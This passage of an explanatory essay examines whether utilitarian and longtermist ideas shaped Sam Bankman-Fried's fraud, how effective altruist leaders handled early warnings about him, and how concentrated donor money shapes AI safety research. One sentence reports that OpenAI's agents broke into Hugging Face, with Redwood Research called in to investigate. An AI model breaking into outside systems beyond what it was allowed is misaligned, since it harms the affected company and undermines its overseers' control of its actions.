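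If Ellison is right, Bankman-Fried knew the argument MacAskill relies on and had rejected it, despite what he once wrote on Facebook. She was not a neutral witness, since she had pleaded guilty, was testifying for the prosecution and, according to that day's Associated Press report, blamed him for corrupting her values. His utilitarianism is not in doubt, because he had described it to Cowen himself. The evidence for his contempt for the rules against lying and stealing depends more on her testimony.

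At Bankman-Fried's sentencing in March 2024, his lawyer Marc Mukasey argued in his favour that he did not make decisions with malice in his heart but "with math in his head". Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) recounts that the prosecutor Nicolas Roos replied that a man who thought this way would do it again if he believed the mathematics justified it.

Judge Kaplan seemed to agree with Roos. He returned to another part of Ellison's testimony, in which Bankman-Fried said he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made it twice as good. For a risk-neutral player, that bet breaks even, and slightly better odds would make it attractive. Blockworks' *SBF’s ambitions went too far, judge says when handing down 25-year sentence* reported that Kaplan described Bankman-Fried as willing to flip the coin if the chances of avoiding catastrophe were "imperceptibly greater".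 Kaplan called this a "leitmotif" of his judgment of the case.

Yet expected-value reasoning can serve political ambition as well as philanthropy, and the calculation Kaplan attributed to Bankman-Fried was selfish. Coinage's *Inside the Courtroom Where SBF Was Sentenced to 25 Years* quotes Kaplan's description of him weighing the consequences of getting caught, discounted by their probability, against the gain from getting away with it. "The goal was power and influence," Kaplan said, according to The Nation's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Hallucinations of Grandeur*. Fortune (2024) put his political donations at more than $93 million and noted that he once gave himself a 5 percent chance of becoming president. Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, reported that the appeals court took a similar view in June 2026, writing that he had used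 FTX "as his own personal piggy bank".

Kaplan's account counts against Torres's argument, because a man who steals to gain power for himself doesn't need a theory about future generations to motivate him. It also counts against MacAskill's reply. In *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried*, the writer Molly White lists three statements that Kaplan found to be perjury, including Bankman-Fried's denial that he knew Alameda would have to borrow from FTX to repay its lenders in June 2022. If he did know, it is hard to call the decision mindless, even if he never worked out its expected value.

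However, a judge can decide how dangerous someone is without settling why he wanted power. A utilitarian might want power for himself or for the good he expects to do with it, and may not be able to tell which. MacAskill thinks it quite possible for someone to keep believing he is acting for a good cause after other motives have taken over.

### Whether he meant any of it

Some of the best evidence that Bankman-Fried's ethics were fake is a Twitter conversation he had with Kelsey Piper, a journalist at *Vox*, a few days after the collapse. Piper asked whether the "ethics stuff" had been "mostly a front". He answered "Yeah" and added that this was not all of it, "but it's a lot", as Futurism reported. According to White's *The FTX trial, day eleven*, his lawyers tried and failed to keep the messages out of the trial. Kaplan later cited a rude remark about regulators from the same conversation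 as an admission that Bankman-Fried's lobbying for crypto regulation had been an act.

If "ethics" here meant effective altruism, that undermines Torres's theory, since a longtermist argument can hardly corrupt somebody who never believed it. Some effective altruists think Bankman-Fried was dismissing only the ordinary rules of honest dealing, which he had praised in public for the sake of his reputation, and that he remained a utilitarian throughout. If so, he was admitting to roughly what Ellison described. According to CoinMarketCap, Bankman-Fried said he had been "venting" to someone he considered a friend and had not meant the messages to be public. That explains his tone but doesn't settle what he meant. A jury later convicted him of fraud, so his statements about his own sincerity are weak evidence.

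MacAskill finds it very hard to believe that Bankman-Fried's interest in effective altruism was all an act. Bankman-Fried was about 20 when they met, the movement barely had a name, and there was little to gain by faking an interest in it. If he was pretending, MacAskill said, it was "the most wild long con ever". Greenberg, who had interviewed several people who knew Bankman-Fried, also thought he probably did genuinely believe in utilitarianism, at least.

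Bankman-Fried's way of life is weaker evidence of his motives than either side has claimed. MacAskill saw a vegan who dressed shabbily, usually cooked his own dinner and hardly ever took a weekend off, but such habits are as consistent with wanting power as with wanting to give everything away. MacAskill also estimated that a one-tenth share of a $30 million penthouse came to about 0.01 percent of Bankman-Fried's wealth. After the collapse, however, he listened again to an old interview in which Bankman-Fried said that he liked nice apartments.

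Greenberg's theory concerned Bankman-Fried's feelings rather than his beliefs. He thought Bankman-Fried might have little or no capacity for guilt or emotional empathy, and quoted him as writing "my empathy is fake, my feelings are fake". MacAskill thought this possible but said depression, autism or medication could also make someone seem emotionally flat. If Greenberg is right, that would help explain why the same philosophy is harmless in most people. A utilitarian with ordinary feelings who reasons his way to robbing a million customers will probably recoil and look for the error.

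### Longtermism, utilitarianism and indifference to risk

Torres's case against longtermism also relies on utilitarianism, but people can hold either view without the other. Indifference to risk is an attitude to gambling, which a person can have without holding any moral theory.

The evidence for blaming longtermism is the weakest. Bankman-Fried's consequentialist upbringing, which taught him to judge acts by their results, and his early focus on farm animals came a decade or more before his large longtermist donations. Longtermism did later influence where he gave. By the time he spoke to Cowen, he wanted to spend his next million on preparing for pandemics, which he thought might be the most important cause for humanity's long-term future, and he was already funding a lobbying group in which his brother was heavily involved.

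Bankman-Fried would not have needed to appeal to future people to justify the fraud, either. Farmers slaughter tens of billions of animals a year, so a utilitarian who counts animal suffering could already see the losses of FTX's customers as small by comparison. Much of the stolen money also went to Alameda's lenders, investments and real estate, which is not how someone trying to prevent extinction would spend it. The political donations are harder to classify, because someone worried about pandemics has good reason to want influence in Washington.

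This evidence does not rule out that longtermism played a part. A belief that Bankman-Fried picked up later could still have raised the stakes in his mind and made him more impatient. But his answer to Cowen fits badly with the usual longtermist programme, which aims above all to lower the chance that humanity ends. Ten rounds of Cowen's game raise that chance to 99.88 percent. A longtermist could accept the bet only if they were also strictly risk-neutral, and then the risk-neutrality would be what made the bet look good.

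Utilitarianism and indifference to risk fit the fraud better, especially together. Ellison said Bankman-Fried saw nothing wrong with lying in itself, and he said himself that he would accept a high chance of ruin for a large enough prize. A more cautious utilitarian would have worried about getting caught, and a gambler who refused to steal would have lost only money he was entitled to risk. Kaplan's explanation, that Bankman-Fried wanted power and thought he would get away with it, depends on his indifference to risk but not on his utilitarianism.

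In *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen*, published in *Vox*, Dylan Matthews (2022) took a position between Torres and MacAskill. He blamed a culture that he called "deeply immature and myopic", rather than "longtermism per se", earning to give, or the movement's reliance on billionaires, and said that this culture had enabled Bankman-Fried and Ellison. The philosopher Chappell (2022), in *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"*, considered that passage the most accurate part of the article, though he thought Matthews went on to draw the wrong lesson.

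MacAskill's admissions partly support this view. He wrote in 2024 that he had emphasised what was distinctive about effective altruism and treated the warning against naive utilitarianism as "an afterthought". Greenberg said the younger effective altruists he met often seemed "gung ho on utilitarianism", while senior people talked about moral uncertainty and side constraints. A student could easily have learned the exciting part of the philosophy without learning its restraints.

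Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum challenged MacAskill's claim that there had been no calculation. They argued that ideas can shape an attitude even if nobody works out an expected value. A person who has spent years insisting that only the expected total matters may stop noticing what could go wrong. One commenter under *Personal reflections on FTX* wrote that effective altruists had committed more than 10 percent of the largest financial frauds in history while running less than 0.1 percent of the world's startups. But that figure depends heavily on a single case, and the commenter chose the group after the event, a method that would make vegans and MIT physics graduates look just as dangerous.

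MacAskill's best answer is that people with no such philosophy also commit fraud, and more often than he had supposed. He cited figures gathered by Ben West, another effective altruist. Fraud turned up at 1 or 2 percent of the companies that had gone through Y Combinator, a startup programme. Among billionaires who had signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of one's wealth, courts had ruled against about 10 percent over some form of financial misconduct. Crypto was also poorly regulated, and prosecutors and regulators had pursued the heads of several other crypto companies. So many frauds have nothing to do with utilitarianism that fraud by a rich young man running an exchange without a board hardly needs a special explanation.

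This makes the ideas less necessary to explain what happened, but it doesn't show that they had no effect. MacAskill himself had said they might have mattered through an attitude to risk. Base rates are also weak evidence about Ellison, who testified that the philosophy had changed what she was willing to do.

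## Warnings, donors and the money behind AI safety

Several leaders of effective altruism had heard complaints about Bankman-Fried four years before FTX failed. Some of them later worked for his foundation or accepted its grants. Torres's charge in Truthdig that these leaders took crypto money without asking enough about it partly concerns those complaints. Gebru's claim about AI research raises a similar worry about how depending on a few rich donors affects people's judgement.

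### The 2018 split at Alameda

Alameda began as an effective altruist project. Bankman-Fried started it with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and they planned to donate half the profits. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, the donor Luke Ding invested $6 million and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency ether.

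Within months, the firm's managers wanted Bankman-Fried out. In April 2018 four of them called him into a conference room in Berkeley, offered to buy him out and threatened to quit if he refused. In a document they prepared, they accused him of "gross negligence", of misreporting numbers and of failing to tell investors about poor performance. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. He turned the offer down the next day, and the four left along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer there, told TIME that Alameda had no clear record of its trades and did not know how much money it had.

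Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky, according to TIME's sources. At least three people warned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019. The sources said the warnings were that Bankman-Fried had lied, had inappropriate relationships with subordinates, and had taken full ownership of the company after promising to share it. In an email TIME reviewed, someone complained that MacAskill had dismissed such worries as "rumor".

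In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill describes a dispute about management that he heard about only afterwards, from people who called Bankman-Fried reckless, bad at handling conflict and too keen to double down. In hindsight he thinks this foreshadowed what happened at FTX. At the time he agreed with the people who had left Alameda that it would probably fail. When it made a fortune instead, he concluded that they had been mistaken or that Bankman-Fried had matured.

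Some of the people who had left seem to have concluded the same. The investor most involved in the dispute kept a smaller stake in Alameda. Former staff, investors and advisers with grievances went on to advise the Future Fund, take its grants or keep much of their own wealth on FTX. Several people who had left or reduced their investment checked MacAskill's summary and told him it was accurate.

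This is good evidence that they did not expect Bankman-Fried to steal deposits, since few people would leave their savings with someone they expected to steal them. It is weaker evidence that they had come to trust him in general. A commenter under MacAskill's post pointed out that staying on good terms with FTX also helped people keep access to its money, while staying away hurt people's careers.

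The two accounts also disagree about what the warnings were. MacAskill lists faults of management and judgement, whereas TIME's sources say they complained of dishonesty. The difference matters because Alameda's later profits could refute a prediction that it would go broke, but not a claim that Bankman-Fried lied to investors, since dishonest companies can be profitable for years.

Nobody told the movement's leaders about a crime. The early employees who spoke to the magazine said they had not foreseen a fraud on this scale. In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, another former employee noted that people who quit before FTX existed could not have known first-hand about its improper relationship with Alameda. But the leaders did not need proof of a crime to be careful about recommending Bankman-Fried. In 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Elon Musk as a possible investor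 in Twitter. Musk asked by text whether MacAskill vouched for him, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

MacAskill later explained that he had only wanted Musk and Bankman-Fried to talk. He was in touch with Musk because Musk had pledged to give away at least half of his fortune, a donation that would be worth over $100 billion. He had renewed contact with Bankman-Fried in 2021 for much the same reason. A former colleague of MacAskill's told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he hadn't been "super wealthy". Money therefore plausibly explains the second chance, but not how leaders reacted in 2018, when Bankman-Fried was not yet rich.

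Other warnings came later and had no effect. One commenter on MacAskill's post had estimated in November 2021 that FTX's customers had a 10 percent chance per year of losing their money, through hacking or bad investments rather than fraud. The commenter had also heard that FTX was spending its dollars recklessly, partly to prop up the price of its own token, and told someone who later forgot most of it. The commenter had halved the estimate by March 2022 and later lost some savings in the bankruptcy.

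### What the investigations covered

Three groups with access to inside information looked at Effective Ventures after the collapse, but none published an account of who had heard what about Bankman-Fried.

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Mintz found no evidence that any employee, project leader or trustee had known about the criminal fraud. Effective Ventures announced that result but kept the details private, saying that publication could expose confidences and waive legal privilege. The finding does not rule out that leaders who knew nothing about the stolen deposits ignored good reasons to think Bankman-Fried was a liar.

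MacAskill had a blog post ready in March 2023, but he recalls Mintz telling him that posting it would bring the firm close to considering resigning. The lawyers feared that his account would influence other witnesses.

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into the British half of Effective Ventures in December 2022 to examine whether the trustees had protected the charity's money and how they had handled conflicts of interest. *Charity Inquiry* (2024) concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and properly after FTX collapsed, but the Commission was less satisfied with the period before. One trustee ran the FTX Foundation and another advised the Future Fund, and it was not always clear on whose behalf they were acting. The charity had not required new trustees to disclose possible conflicts until October 2022, a month before FTX failed.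 Still, the Commission found no evidence that anyone had mishandled a conflict over FTX's money. The inquiry did not cover the warnings from 2018.

Rebecca Kagan resigned from the board of Effective Ventures US in 2023. *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* attributed this to disagreements with the boards' strategy over the previous few months and said she planned to explain herself publicly. She then decided against it because of the personal toll and because she doubted it would change anything. In 2024 she wrote briefly that she had disagreed with the board and the movement's leaders over their conduct before and after FTX's collapse. She thought some leaders had ignored warning signs and promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person, and she called for an outside investigation with public results.

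Some effective altruists thought such an investigation would achieve little. They argued that gossip is a poor way to catch fraud, so a better record of who heard which rumour would not prevent the next fraud. A bank would check its accounts rather than hope that its executives heard something. This is a sensible view of fraud prevention, but Kagan was also asking about leadership. If somebody believed Bankman-Fried was dishonest and backed him because his donations were so large, people in the movement have reason to want to know, even if that person could never have uncovered the fraud.

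Effective Ventures introduced background checks on large donors, replaced every member of both boards and began to split its projects into independent organisations.

### What the Future Fund paid for

Four months after its public launch, the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*. AI accounted for 76 of these but $20 million, or about 15 percent, of the money. The fund spent more on effective altruism itself ($34 million) and on biological risks and recovery from catastrophes ($30 million). By the time FTX collapsed, the total had passed $160 million, according to TIME. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that about $32 million went to AI safety between February and August.

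Much of the AI money passed through "regrantors". The fund gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each, and let them choose projects. Staff screened the choices for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. Regrantors chose 60 of the 76 AI grants. One of the largest was $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 for a summer of study or research, mostly in AI safety.

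The small grants fit Gebru's argument well. The fund's staff wanted to influence people's careers, and they reported with approval that a quick grant had persuaded a law student to work on biosecurity rather than join a law firm.

The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they wrote that the fund would be unable to honour "many committed grants". Groups that had already received money risked having to return it, because a bankruptcy estate can try to recover what a company gave away shortly before it collapsed. Effective Ventures' two charities repaid $26.8 million, all they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid $4.2 million and the American one about $22.5 million.

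*How FTX's collapse impacts AI*, citing *The New York Times*, reports that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of this, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic, which develops large language models and describes safety as central to its work. That left about $30 million for all the others.

This investment is better evidence than the Future Fund's grants for Gebru's claim that the donors' money helped build large models. However, FTX bought shares, and investors with no interest in philosophy were buying shares in AI companies too. The bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which helped repay customers.

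### Whether research follows the donors

After FTX failed, AI safety relied even more on Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main funder is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* put 2024 grants for AI safety at $111.2 million, of which Open Philanthropy provided $63.6 million, or 57 percent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn mainly finances, gave $13.2 million, the US National Science Foundation about $10 million, and OpenAI $9.9 million.

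The 57 percent figure depends on what counts as AI safety. The estimate covers work on existential and similar risks from advanced AI, and leaves out research on privacy, fairness and jobs, which are closer to Gebru's concerns. It also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, roughly $32 million a year for four companies, according to the same overview. Adding that sum lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 44 percent. The British government's AI taskforce, announced in 2023 with £100 million, would lower it further. But some of the public money came from Open Philanthropy itself, which supplied $5 million of the $20 million that the National Science Foundation planned to spend over two years.

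Funding has grown since then, but the shares are harder to work out from public records. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Coefficient Giving gave around $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, but some of its AI grants are not public. Longview Philanthropy directed more than $60 million that year, over twice its 2024 figure. In the first half of 2026, the total on its website rose from $89 million to $266 million, a pace of about $350 million a year. Longview also funds other causes, such as nuclear weapons policy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, with about $29 million of it (86 percent) for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

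The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that rich technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. This spending helped train people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. So Gebru is right that donors helped decide which dangers researchers studied. It's harder to show that they decided the direction of AI research as a whole. By the start of 2025, Anthropic alone had raised more than $7 billion from investors, over 60 times the previous year's grants for AI safety. Companies would have had commercial reasons to build larger models even without those grants.

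It is also unclear whether the safety money sped up or slowed that race. Some people inside the field share Gebru's suspicion. A commenter under the overview argued that research such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could increase the danger because a company needs some control over a model before it can sell it. A good example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The overview counts it among OpenAI's contributions to safety, but it also helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

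But some of the movement's money and effort goes into opposing AI companies. ControlAI, which campaigns about the risk of extinction, has paid for videos by popular YouTube creators, one of which drew 1.6 million views. Donors who wanted only to help the companies would have little reason to fund campaigns like this.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues more cynically that AI companies talk about possible future harms such as extinction to distract people from present ones. He compares them with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI companies could benefit from such a distraction, but that doesn't show that safety researchers are insincere, and some of them investigate the companies for a living.

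Redwood Research is the best recent example of donors paying to build expertise that was available when an AI company needed scrutiny. Coefficient Giving supports the nonprofit with a $36 million grant, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators.

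Stan worries about where the next grants will come from. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Independent scrutiny of these companies would then depend partly on their share prices. Researchers can criticise a company whose shareholders fund their work, but a damaging finding might reduce the budget for the next investigation.

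Journalism could face the same problem. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported in October that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement was paying for coverage of AI. A donor who pays only for stories about AI affects what newspapers cover, even if the reporters are entirely independent.

### Anthropic's money and the new critics

Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026 made these questions more pressing. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reported that investors had discussed a $2 trillion valuation before the listing, which would make the company's pledged shares worth about $100 billion.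 Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations in the world.

Not all of this money will go to effective altruist causes, but much of it might. Dina (2026) noted in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* that the movement was still recovering from FTX's collapse. Netflix released *The Altruists*, a drama about Bankman-Fried and Ellison, on the day of Anthropic's debut.

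FTX's collapse is a useful warning even if nobody at Anthropic does anything wrong. In 2022 some people left paid jobs to start AI safety projects because the Future Fund had made money plentiful. When the fund vanished, more people were competing for roughly the same funding that had existed before it. An honest company's shares can also lose half their value, and organisations that have hired staff in the expectation of money from those shares will then have to lay some of them off.

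According to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, the analyst Anton Leicht argued for finding a wider range of funders before newly rich employees of AI companies start spending on policy, which he expected to happen within a year. Having more donors would protect the field if one of them failed, as FTX did, but it would do less to answer Gebru's criticism if most of them had made their fortunes at the same few companies.

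Others now attack the same donors for a very different reason. Trump administration officials criticised effective altruism in September 2026 while arguing for less regulation of AI. In October Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer who opposes the AI safety movement, published a map of nearly $3 billion in funding. The total combines past spending with projected sums, so it doesn't measure how much influence donors have already bought. Promised money may also never be paid, as the Future Fund's unpaid grantees found.

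These critics and Gebru agree that a small group of donors has too much influence, but the officials want to leave AI companies freer to build. Gebru wants companies to answer for the harm their systems cause, and she wants researchers to have funding from neither the companies nor the billionaires who back them.
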